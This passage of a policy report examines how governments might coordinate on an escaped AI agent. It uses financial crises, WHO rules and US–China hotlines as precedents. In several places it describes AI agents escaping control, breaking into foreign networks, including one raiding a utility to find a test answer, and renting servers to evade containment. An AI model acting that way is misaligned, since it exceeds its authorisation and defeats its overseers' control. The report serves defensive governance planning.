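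The reasons for silence might also be weaker in an AI incident. A country with a disease outbreak is both the victim and the apparent source, so it is harmed by reporting. In an AI incident, the victim and the source are often in different countries. Australia had little to lose by announcing that an American company's agent had broken into its website. The home authority is in a harder position because a US warning about an American model could lead other governments to block the model, as they blocked flights from South Africa.

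The promise of confidentiality would need to change for AI incidents. WHO can check a report for several days while other governments wait, because most outbreaks grow slowly enough to allow it. If an AI agent were opening accounts at hosting providers in ten countries, those countries would need the account details before anyone had finished checking the report. One solution is to share the facts that defenders need, such as server addresses, without naming the country or company responsible, as emergency response teams can already do.

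The deadlines are also too long for the first day of a fast incident, because 24 hours counts as prompt at every step. Shorter deadlines would help with notification, but a committee of experts will always need hours to convene, hear from the affected governments and agree on wording. The May 2026 declaration offers a better approach, in which one official acts first and the committee reviews the decision afterwards.

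Even a perfect declaration would not stop the agent. Non-binding advice can work against a disease because every government wants to protect its own people and can isolate its own patients. With an AI agent, a hundred governments could follow the advice and still achieve less than the home authority could with one order. The regulations cannot make a country act for the benefit of others, and the United States, which has the most leading AI developers, has rejected the latest version.

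## What do financial crises show about joint decisions over a weekend?

WHO can only advise governments during an emergency, but when a large international bank fails, several governments have to make binding decisions at once, usually over a weekend. New York's stock market closes at 4 pm on Friday. In summer, Tokyo's opens 52 hours later, at 8 pm on Sunday in New York. Until then investors cannot sell the bank's shares and few customers can move large sums, so officials have time to find a buyer or agree on a rescue. Finance is therefore the closest precedent for an AI incident in which several countries must give binding orders within about 48 hours.

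### Lehman Brothers: who asked whom

In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers was running out of money. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) reconstructs the weekend when officials tried to sell it to the British bank Barclays. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, gave him written answers but no interviews. CNN Money's *A flag on the play* is the source for the call on Sunday morning.

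| September 2008 | Who spoke to whom | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 | Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to Callum McCarthy, chairman of the FSA | New York is assembling a group of banks to rescue Lehman |
| Friday 12, morning | John Varley, head of Barclays, to Henry Paulson, US Treasury secretary | Barclays is interested; Paulson wants a bid before the weekend ends |
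| Friday 12, later | Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, to Paulson | No deal if the risk to Barclays is inappropriate; Paulson accepts this and says New York might help |
| Friday 12, evening | Paulson to the heads of 12 banks | They must find a solution, and the government will not pay |
| Saturday 13, evening | Barclays to the FSA | New York wants Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations, which requires a shareholder vote |
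| Saturday 13, evening | McCarthy to Geithner | A proposal of this kind would raise significant issues, but the FSA has not received one |
| Sunday 14, about 9.45 am | Paulson to Lehman's president | The FSA has turned the deal down |

The guarantee mattered because a takeover takes months to complete. Until then, firms that trade with the failing bank want to know who will pay them if the takeover collapses. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's top lawyer, testified in *Too Big to Fail* that JPMorgan had given such a guarantee when it bought Bear Stearns in March 2008. Barclays would have needed days or weeks to hold a vote on giving one.

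American officials blamed Britain. Baxter told Valukas he believed the British government did not want Barclays to buy Lehman. The FSA answered that heavy losses at Barclays could have spread through the British financial system, and McCarthy said there was no precedent for waiving the vote. Christopher Cox, who headed the American securities regulator, did not consider the FSA unreasonable. The New York Fed would not provide the guarantee either. Baxter says the law let it lend against good collateral but not promise an unlimited sum without collateral. By then private banks had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hardest-to-sell assets. Each government thought the other should bear the remaining risk, and no official had authority over both.

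The obstacle was foreseeable. On Wednesday 10 September, New York Fed staff drafted a plan for the weekend that listed shareholder approval and the consent of foreign regulators among the open issues. Yet Baxter says his side learned only on Sunday that Barclays could not give the guarantee without a vote. Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports that Paulson had already pressed Darling about the shareholder rules during the previous week. If so, the Treasury knew about the problem before the lawyers who had to solve it. A call on Wednesday to ask which British approvals a sale would need, and how long each would take, could have given both sides four days to work on the problem instead of one.

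Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The New York Fed kept lending to its American trading arm, about $28 billion on the first night, and on Tuesday Barclays returned with an offer for most of that arm's assets. The London arm had depended on its American parent for cash, which surprised officials at the New York Fed. The FSA asked the New York Fed to lend to the London arm too, but it refused. Baxter had assumed that the Bank of England could lend to it. The London arm went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, and its trading partners could not get at their positions while prices moved against them.

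Two authorities could make the same mistake in an AI incident if each assumed that the other was able to reach a particular server.

Lehman consisted of 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) lists separate insolvency proceedings in nine more places, including Japan and Bermuda, and describes coordination among them as "limited, at best". This was mainly because an insolvency official has a duty to the creditors of one company and may breach it by helping the creditors of another, even when both companies belonged to the same bank.

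### Fortis and Landsbanki: each country for itself

Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer that had overstretched itself by buying part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. On Sunday 28 September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into Fortis. The joint rescue lasted five days, until the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses outright on 3 October. Belgium took over almost all of the Belgian bank and arranged to sell three-quarters of it to BNP Paribas of France.

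The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years and routinely shared information, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that they interpreted the situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was. Authorities can share data and still reach different judgements, as RAND's exercise suggested for an attack by AI agents. In December the Brussels appeal court suspended the Belgian sale because shareholders had not approved it, and the parties could not complete it until May 2009, after renegotiating the terms.

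Governments could avoid a split along national lines. On 9 October 2008, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to jointly guarantee the borrowing of another bank, Dexia. Belgium took 60.5 per cent of the risk, France 36.5 and Luxembourg 3. These shares roughly matched how much of the bank each country's public bodies and institutional investors already owned, which gave the governments a formula to start from. The guarantee kept Dexia going for another three years, until the governments broke it up in 2011.

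Britain acted alone against Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank with about 300,000 British savers in its online Icesave accounts. Iceland's regulator took control of the bank on 7 October 2008, and British ministers feared that Iceland would protect only its own savers. The next morning the Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which also covers foreign actions that threaten the British economy. Iceland protested that an ally had used an anti-terrorism law against it. The Treasury lifted the order in June 2009.

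Britain needed such a blunt tool partly because Icesave was a branch, which is legally part of the foreign bank. A subsidiary is a separate company that the host country supervises. Another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, had a British subsidiary, and on 8 October Britain used a law on failing banks to move the deposits in the subsidiary's online accounts to the Dutch bank ING.

This protected savers in Britain but hurt people elsewhere. Kaupthing's British subsidiary owned a bank in the Isle of Man that had placed about half its assets with its London parent. About 10,000 depositors had £840 million in the Isle of Man bank, and over £590 million of its assets were stuck in London. The island's government offered up to £150 million in partial compensation. A country that blocks traffic or seizes servers to contain an AI agent could do similar harm to neighbours that depend on the same infrastructure.

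### Swap lines: dollars through foreign central banks

Central banks cooperated far more smoothly during the same weeks. Many European and Asian banks had taken short-term dollar loans to pay for long-term investments. From August 2007 other banks became reluctant to lend to them, and the central banks in their home countries could print euros or yen but not dollars.

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), solved this with swap lines, which Fleming and Klagge (2010), in *The Federal Reserve’s Foreign Exchange Swap Lines*, describe in detail. A swap with the European Central Bank (ECB) worked as follows, with an illustrative exchange rate of $1.40 to the euro:

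1. The ECB sells the Fed €10 billion for $14 billion at the market rate.
2. At the same time, the ECB promises to buy the euros back on a set date at the same rate, so neither side can lose from a change in the exchange rate.
3. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area. It chooses which banks qualify and what collateral they must provide.
4. The banks repay the ECB with interest. If one of them defaults, the ECB bears the loss.
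5. The ECB returns the $14 billion to the Fed, passes on the interest and gets its €10 billion back.

The Fed dealt with one counterpart it knew well, and the authority that knew the local banks made the loans, so the Fed did not have to examine any European banks.

| Date | Change | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | First lines, with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank | $24 billion available |
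| 18 September 2008 | Japan, Britain and Canada join | Limit of $67 billion before this date |
| 24 September 2008 | Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark join | $620 billion available by 12 October |
| 13–14 October 2008 | The Fed removes the limits for the ECB, Britain, Switzerland and Japan | Over $330 billion already lent |
| 28–29 October 2008 | New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore join | 14 central banks in all |
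| Week ending 10 December 2008 | Peak | Over $580 billion lent |

At their peak, the swaps made up more than a quarter of the Fed's assets. The Fed added three central banks to the arrangement within three days of Lehman's bankruptcy. It could move this fast because the arrangement already worked, and the Fed had set up similar thirty-day lines after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Fleming and Klagge also measured how much more interest foreign banks paid than American banks to borrow dollars. The announcement that the Fed would remove the limits had little visible effect on this gap. It began to narrow in early November, after more of the dollars had reached the banks, and by late January 2009 it had fallen to between 0.02 and 0.06 percentage points. The order of events suggests that the dollars mattered more than the announcement, though other rescue measures were under way at the time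 and Fleming and Klagge call their own assessment preliminary.

### The joint rate cut

On 8 October 2008, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland cut their interest rates at the same time. All but the Swiss cut by half a percentage point. The Fed's rate-setting committee had voted in a conference call the evening before.

Each central bank changed only its own rate, using a power it exercised several times a year. The banks had to agree on little more than the size of the cuts and the time of the announcement. The police forces that took down Emotet worked in much the same way.

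The cut did not stop the panic. The Dow Jones index of American share prices fell by 18 per cent that week. Central banks had shown they could act together overnight, but cheaper borrowing did little for banks that nobody trusted enough to lend to.

### Why central banks were faster than governments

Chatham House, a British policy institute, says the response in 2008 was fast because the crisis harmed all the major economies, officials understood how it spread, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few people held the authority to act.

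This fits the swap lines well. A handful of governors could approve them under existing law, without a parliamentary vote. The governors also knew one another, like the vetted members of FIRST, because the heads of the main central banks meet in Basel about every two months.

But Lehman and Fortis failed during the same crisis, with the same institutions and many of the same officials involved. The difference seems to be who stood to lose. With a swap line, each central bank bore the risk of lending to its own banks, and the Fed gained because calmer markets abroad also helped American banks. The Lehman sale required Britain to let one of its largest banks take on an American firm's debts. Fortis required three governments to keep funding a bank whose losses nobody could estimate. Governments were willing to talk because they shared the danger, but they acted quickly together only when none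 of them had to pay for another country's problem.

Fast cooperation also left countries out. The Fed chose its partners and turned down Iceland, whose banks were about to collapse. Chatham House adds that poorer countries affected by the crisis had little say in the rules that followed. In an AI incident, a small group of countries with leading developers could likewise move quickly without helping the countries under attack.

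A containment order could place little burden on the home authority if it affected only the accounts an agent was using. Authorities would find it much harder to agree to shut down a popular American model to protect hospitals in Spain, because the United States would bear most of the burden and Spain would get most of the benefit.

### What governments built after 2008

The Basel Committee considered two radical solutions. Governments could agree in advance on how to share the losses of an international bank, or they could make each bank keep separate money in every country where it operates. The committee thought the first was unlikely to win broad agreement soon, and its members disagreed about the merits of the second. It recommended a compromise that assumes each country will put its own interests first in a crisis, but gives all of them compatible powers and a plan to work from.

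The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators, turned this approach into an international standard. Its Key Attributes, which G20 leaders endorsed in November 2011, list the powers a country should have for resolution, which means closing or rescuing a failing bank without a taxpayer bailout. One of the main tools is a bail-in, in which the authorities wipe out the shareholders and turn the bank's debts to certain investors into new shares, so that the investors absorb the losses and the bank can open on Monday.

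The standard also requires a crisis management group for each of the roughly 30 largest international banks. The group brings together the home authorities and the most important foreign ones, and its members sign a cooperation agreement about their roles and what information they will share. They plan for the bank's failure while it is still healthy. (Some proposals would create similar standing groups around each AI developer.)

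For many of these banks, the home authority plans to act only on the parent company while the foreign subsidiaries stay open. The host authorities agree to hold back, and they are more likely to do so if they have seen the plan and trust the people in charge of it. Neither the standard nor the group can force them to, since the FSB's decisions are not legally binding.

### Silicon Valley Bank: two countries, two decisions

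The new arrangements faced their first large test in March 2023. Credit Suisse and three American regional banks, with total assets of more than $1 trillion, had to close or be rescued, according to the Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026).

Silicon Valley Bank in California lost $42 billion in deposits on Thursday 9 March, and regulators closed it the next day. That Friday evening, the Bank of England said it intended to put Silicon Valley Bank's British arm into insolvency. British officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer. On Sunday evening, American officials announced that they would protect the parent bank's depositors. Early on Monday, HSBC bought the British arm, which held about £6.7 billion in deposits, for one pound.

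The British sale was quick because it needed little from the United States. The California bank had run its London business as a branch until August 2022, when it moved it into a British subsidiary. The Bank of England could therefore use the Banking Act 2009, which Parliament had passed after the financial crisis, to transfer the subsidiary's shares to HSBC without the owner's consent. The Treasury used the same Act to adjust rules that would have limited HSBC's ability to support its new purchase. In 2008 British officials had found no precedent for setting a legal requirement aside over a weekend, but by 2023 the Act allowed them to do so.

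The closest equivalent for AI would be a local company that itself controls access to a model in its country, so that the local authority can order it to cut off access. Like the national bans on Grok, such an order would not stop an agent run from another country.

### Credit Suisse: a plan ready but unused

The failure of Credit Suisse tested the crisis management groups more directly. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes how the Swiss regulator, FINMA, began calling intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group in the summer of 2022. That October, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day.

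Over the following months, FINMA and authorities in Britain and the United States worked through the practical problems of a bail-in. The group had left out the American securities regulator, although some of the bank's investors were American. FINMA invited the regulator in November 2022, but it took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the cooperation agreement. FINMA wrote its draft order in German and translated it for foreign officials, who had to prepare to recognise it under their own laws. By the end, FINMA needed five days to carry out a resolution, down from between seven and ten.

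The final run began on Wednesday 15 March 2023. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for help that day, and the two drew up 50 billion francs of support. On Saturday morning, the members of the group received near-final documents for the bail-in. The bail-in would have converted more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares, and the bank would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, around three times the ratio it had reported for the end of 2022.

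On Sunday the Swiss government instead chose a takeover by Credit Suisse's rival UBS. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on it. The Swiss National Bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans across two facilities, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. The Swiss authorities thought a sale would calm customers and markets faster than a bail-in that no government had tried on a bank of this size.

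A shareholder vote had also stood in the way of the Lehman sale. When UBS bought Credit Suisse, the Swiss government could remove the vote in a day because both banks were Swiss and it had power over each of them. If the only willing buyer had been in Paris or New York, Switzerland would have faced the same problem as Paulson did with Lehman. The Financial Stability Board notes that no authority has a standing power to override the shareholders of a bank that buys another.

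The FSB concludes that its framework is sound because the Swiss had a plan they could have carried out. FINMA said it would have used the plan that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. The foreign authorities confirmed they were ready, so the months of meetings had achieved their immediate purpose. Because the Swiss government had a credible fallback, it also did not have to accept whatever terms UBS offered.

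But the FSB was reviewing its own standard, in consultation with the authorities involved, and nobody knows whether the bail-in would have worked. The case does show that officials from several countries can share sensitive information for months and have a joint plan ready on time. It also shows that a cooperation agreement doesn't bind the home authority when it prefers another solution. Foreign members of the group knew a merger was possible, but Switzerland made the choice.

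Authorities outside Switzerland still had to deal with the consequences. As part of the deal, FINMA told Credit Suisse to cancel about 16 billion francs of bonds. Shareholders, who normally take losses first, received UBS shares worth 3 billion. Prices of similar bonds at other banks fell on Monday, and European Union regulators quickly issued a statement that they would make shareholders bear losses before bondholders. The FSB recommends that authorities communicate better with those outside the core group.

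### The legal cost of the emergency order

About 3,000 bondholders challenged the cancellation. In October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's order had no legal basis (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The bonds' terms allowed a cancellation if Credit Suisse reached a defined point of failure. The court found that it had not, because it still met its capital requirements and the public support only supplied it with cash. The government had added a power to cancel such bonds to its emergency decree the same day FINMA used that power. The court held that this provision violated the constitution in several ways.

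The ruling is not final. FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, as Swissinfo's *FINMA appeals decision on Credit Suisse AT1 bonds* reported, and the appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The Federal Administrative Court has put the other cases on hold, according to its notice *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025), and has not decided whether the bondholders should get their bonds back.

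The Swiss state has done better in other court cases about the rescue. Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, describe a Supreme Court ruling that upheld the use of emergency powers. In October the court also found that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled bonuses for senior Credit Suisse managers, as *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports. An appeals court in New York rejected a bondholder suit against Switzerland, according to Frank (2026), in *CS-Übernahme*.

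None of these cases stopped the takeover, which UBS completed in June 2023. The Swiss government acted in a day, and disputes over money continued in court for years. For an AI containment order, that is much better than what happened in the Fortis case, where judges suspended the measure itself. But a government that writes its powers on the day it needs them takes a large legal risk, in this case over bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. A law passed before an incident could specify what an authority may shut down and who compensates whom if the order proves wrong.

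### How an AI agent differs from a bank

A bank needs a licence, and its home supervisor can inspect its records and replace its managers. This is why FINMA could spend nine months preparing for Credit Suisse's failure. The United States has no comparable licence for AI developers, so in this respect they resemble Lehman more than Credit Suisse. The American securities regulator oversaw Lehman's parent company through a voluntary programme, and the New York Fed, which led the rescue attempt, had no supervisory role. That helps explain why its officials did not know how Lehman's London arm got its cash.

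Authorities also know where to find a bank, and a list of its subsidiaries' addresses can stay accurate for months. An AI agent that rents servers under several names might be running in different countries on Saturday and Sunday, so a group of the authorities that were relevant last year could have the wrong members.

An AI agent would not pause for the weekend, and even financial authorities are losing the advantage of a weekend pause. The FSB warns that mobile banking, social media and round-the-clock payments have made bank runs faster, and it has asked how authorities can prepare for them. In one day, customers withdrew four-fifths as much from Silicon Valley Bank as Credit Suisse borrowed in its first emergency loan.

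In a banking crisis, central banks can give officials more time by lending money. The Swiss National Bank's support on Wednesday let officials put off their decision until Sunday, and the swap lines kept foreign banks supplied with dollars for months. A loan would not give a hospital more time to deal with an agent in its network, but responders could slow the agent down, for example by limiting how many requests its model answers or blocking new connections from a suspicious account. As with an emergency loan, officials could do this before they agreed on anything permanent, but it would work only if they knew which model or account to slow down.

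## Could the United States and China warn each other in time?

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and an AI agent that escapes human control in one country could easily end up in the other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for warnings about AI incidents. By early December neither had publicly explained how it would work.

### What the two governments agreed

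China seems to have been keener at first. After a summit in May, it announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. An earlier AI dialogue had met only once, in Geneva in 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations and said follow-up work would continue under those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

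President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results, and each list had three sentences on AI. The White House list announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese list, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same three sentences but uses "AI" in place of "super intelligence".

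The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement. Since the American administration uses the term for AI in general, both texts probably cover the same events. But most people use it for a system far more capable than any human. An American duty officer who read it that way could decide that an agent breaking into a statistics website was not covered.

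The dates differ slightly too. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".

The Chinese list also includes a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which the two sides agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". If an agent got into a military network, officials would have to decide which of the two lines to use.

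### Bessent's account and the November exchange

Bessent spoke again on 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two countries were still building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings.

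EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government must report, or what either side should do after a warning. Staffing matters because trade and finance officials have led the talks, and they are unlikely to recognise an escaped agent. The channel would also need staff overnight, since noon in Washington is one in the morning in Beijing.

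Bessent also spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models. That rule makes sense for a home authority, but the affected authority often knows first. Nothing published gives either government the right to ask whether an agent in its networks comes from the other country. Countries can make this kind of inquiry through WHO when they suspect a disease outbreak.

The Chinese side may want more detail. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the talks for a commentary republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The commentary argues that the channel can't remain a verbal promise, and that the November exchange should define "major risk" and severe loss of control. It also calls for the two sides to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to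 a side that fails to report. The commentary isn't an official position, but American observers have found much the same gaps.

It isn't clear that the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and neither government appears to have reported a separate meeting since. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and Prokerala had suggested in September that this was the meeting the White House meant. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle is useful for weapons but has little bearing on a company's agent that breaks into a network without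 anyone deciding that it should.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety. This disagreement need not block a warning channel between the two countries, since such a channel is not a global rule. But it would make penalties for failing to report much harder to agree on.

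### How an accident could look like an attack

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company to look for the answer to its test. The Chinese defenders would see a skilled intruder working around the clock, using stolen passwords and rented servers in the United States. They would have good reason to suspect American intelligence. The two governments already accuse each other of hacking, and according to CSIS, Trump said after the May summit that Xi had talked to him about American cyberattacks in China.

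Identifying the model wouldn't show who was directing it. A Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude for attacks in 2025, so an American model can be under the direction of China, the United States or nobody.

The American government might know even less than the Chinese defenders. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done in July, and no federal law clearly requires an American developer to report such a breakout to the government. If Chinese officials asked whether the United States was responsible, American officials could check with the military and the intelligence agencies and truthfully say that it was not a government operation. But if they also said that no American was involved, they would be wrong, and a correction two days later would make their denial look like a cover story.

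The safer answer is that the government is not behind the intrusion and is asking its companies about it. But governments seldom even deny involvement, because intelligence agencies avoid confirming or denying their operations. If the United States denied involvement whenever it truthfully could, its silence on another occasion would be taken as an admission.

Meanwhile China would have to act on what it could see. It could cut off foreign traffic, which would at least protect its own networks. It could also retaliate against American systems, which the United States might then take for an unprovoked attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice through the new channel and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

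### What the Cold War lines could do

Washington and Moscow faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. A hotline between the two capitals opened the following August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages give translators time and are less likely to be misunderstood.

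| Line | Who answers | What prompts a message | How often staff use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline (1963) | Operators on duty at all hours, who alert the leaders | A leader's decision | Test messages every hour |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1988) | Duty officers at all hours | Treaty rules, such as notice of a missile launch | Several times a day until 2023 |
| US–China leaders' line (1998) | The leaders' offices | A leader's request for a call | Rarely |
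| US–China defence line (2008) | The defence ministries | A request for a call | Rarely |
| US–China AI incident channel (agreed 2026) | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and a US aircraft carrier sent planes towards the ship. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the planes could otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

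Johnson could send that message because he knew where his planes were going and why. If an American AI agent were out of control in Chinese networks, the president might not know where it was or why it was there.

A working line also doesn't guarantee that governments will use it or be honest when they do. The hotline was 22 years old when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union took almost three days to announce the accident, and by then a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. When President Carter used the hotline in 1979 to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called the answer untruthful.

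The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers allow messages to be sent without a decision by leaders each time. The United States put its centre in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its own in the defence ministry. Duty officers exchange notices in fixed formats when a treaty requires it, for instance at least 24 hours before certain missile launches. They fill in the form and send it without considering whether the message is wise or how it will sound in translation. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices in 12 years, or nearly six a day. Staff who handle that many routine messages know that the equipment works and who is at the other end.

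This traffic depended on the treaties. Most of it stopped in 2023 after Russia suspended New START, although Russia said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents, which makes the centres the closest Cold War precedent for the AI channel. In the best-known case, the Obama administration used them in October 2016 to send a warning about Russian interference in the American election. Russia received the message and continued to deny interfering. Arguments over cyber incidents are usually about who was responsible, whereas a missile notice describes a launch that the sender has planned and the other side can watch on radar.

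### Lines to Beijing that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a direct telephone line between their leaders since 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three people. The United States said it had used faulty maps, but many Chinese officials did not believe this. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week.

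On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island without permission. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not take calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, for about 12 hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The balloon incident of 2023 resembles an AI accident more closely. In early February a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course, and the United States said it was there to spy. American forces shot it down on 4 February, and defence secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The defence line was working, but China declined the call, saying that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere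 for talks.

Political disputes had already weakened the military channels by then. China suspended several of them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. At a summit 15 months later, the two governments agreed to resume military talks, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted among the White House's most successful results from the meeting. Even before the suspension, in 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that the hotline to Beijing had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

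The United States and China have also had a hotline for cyber cases. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to hold regular talks on cybercrime and to set up the hotline for urgent disputes about requests for help. Officials worked out procedures and ran a tabletop exercise, but the talks lapsed after 2017. The 2026 agreement also includes a dialogue and a hotline, but officials have so far done less to prepare for using them.

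These cases may make warnings look less promising than they are. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, Washington was calling to explain or discuss something that had already happened, and Chinese officials may have wanted to agree on a position before anyone spoke. A warning that an American agent is inside a Chinese network would give Beijing information it needs, so Beijing would have more reason to answer. But if American defenders asked whether an agent belonged to a Chinese company, an official in Beijing would risk an embarrassing admission by answering. The channel would probably work better when the home authority already knows about its own agent. In July, a warning sent at that point would have come too late.

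### Is the channel a real first step?

Those who welcome the agreement mostly value the habit it could create. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Abiri, in the Caixin column, calls the agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

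LaRoche objects that a line without shared criteria could fail when it is needed. This seems right about the first hours of an incident, when officials with no threshold to apply will tend to wait for more facts. It is a weaker argument for delaying the line itself. The Washington–Moscow hotline opened with no list of events to report, and more detailed rules came over the following decades. The United States and China could open a staffed line now and add criteria as they agree on them.

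Distrust is a harder problem. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns that distrust could hinder progress and suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. But a warning may reveal to the other side how capable an unreleased model is, which flaw it used and which American systems have the same flaw.

But the sensitive details would also make a warning believable. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 5 per cent chance that an intrusion from American servers is an accident. If an honest government would always report the accident, and a guilty one would make the same claim half the time, the claim alone raises that chance to only about 10 per cent. Now suppose the message also lists the agent's servers and the passwords it stole, which Chinese defenders can check. If a guilty government would reveal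 these in only one case in a hundred, the chance rises to 84 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a warning that leaves out every sensitive detail may not be believed.

A government could identify the servers and passwords involved without describing the model, and that would often be enough for the defenders. Officials would find it easier to agree on this in advance than to argue about it while the agent was running. They could also rehearse easily. A test message sent to Beijing at three in the morning local time would reveal no secrets and would show Washington whether anyone was there to answer.

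## How would the first 24 hours go under today's arrangements?

Governments and research bodies have rehearsed parts of an AI emergency, but apparently nobody has published a rehearsal in which several governments had to contain one escaped agent. The existing findings help estimate where a real response would lose time.

### AI exercises

The closest rehearsals took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the first half of the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for a wave of cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, a competitor openly released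 an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had through one company.

The officials had no agreed trigger for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. They didn't know which critical infrastructure was most exposed and could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help. Participants found specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

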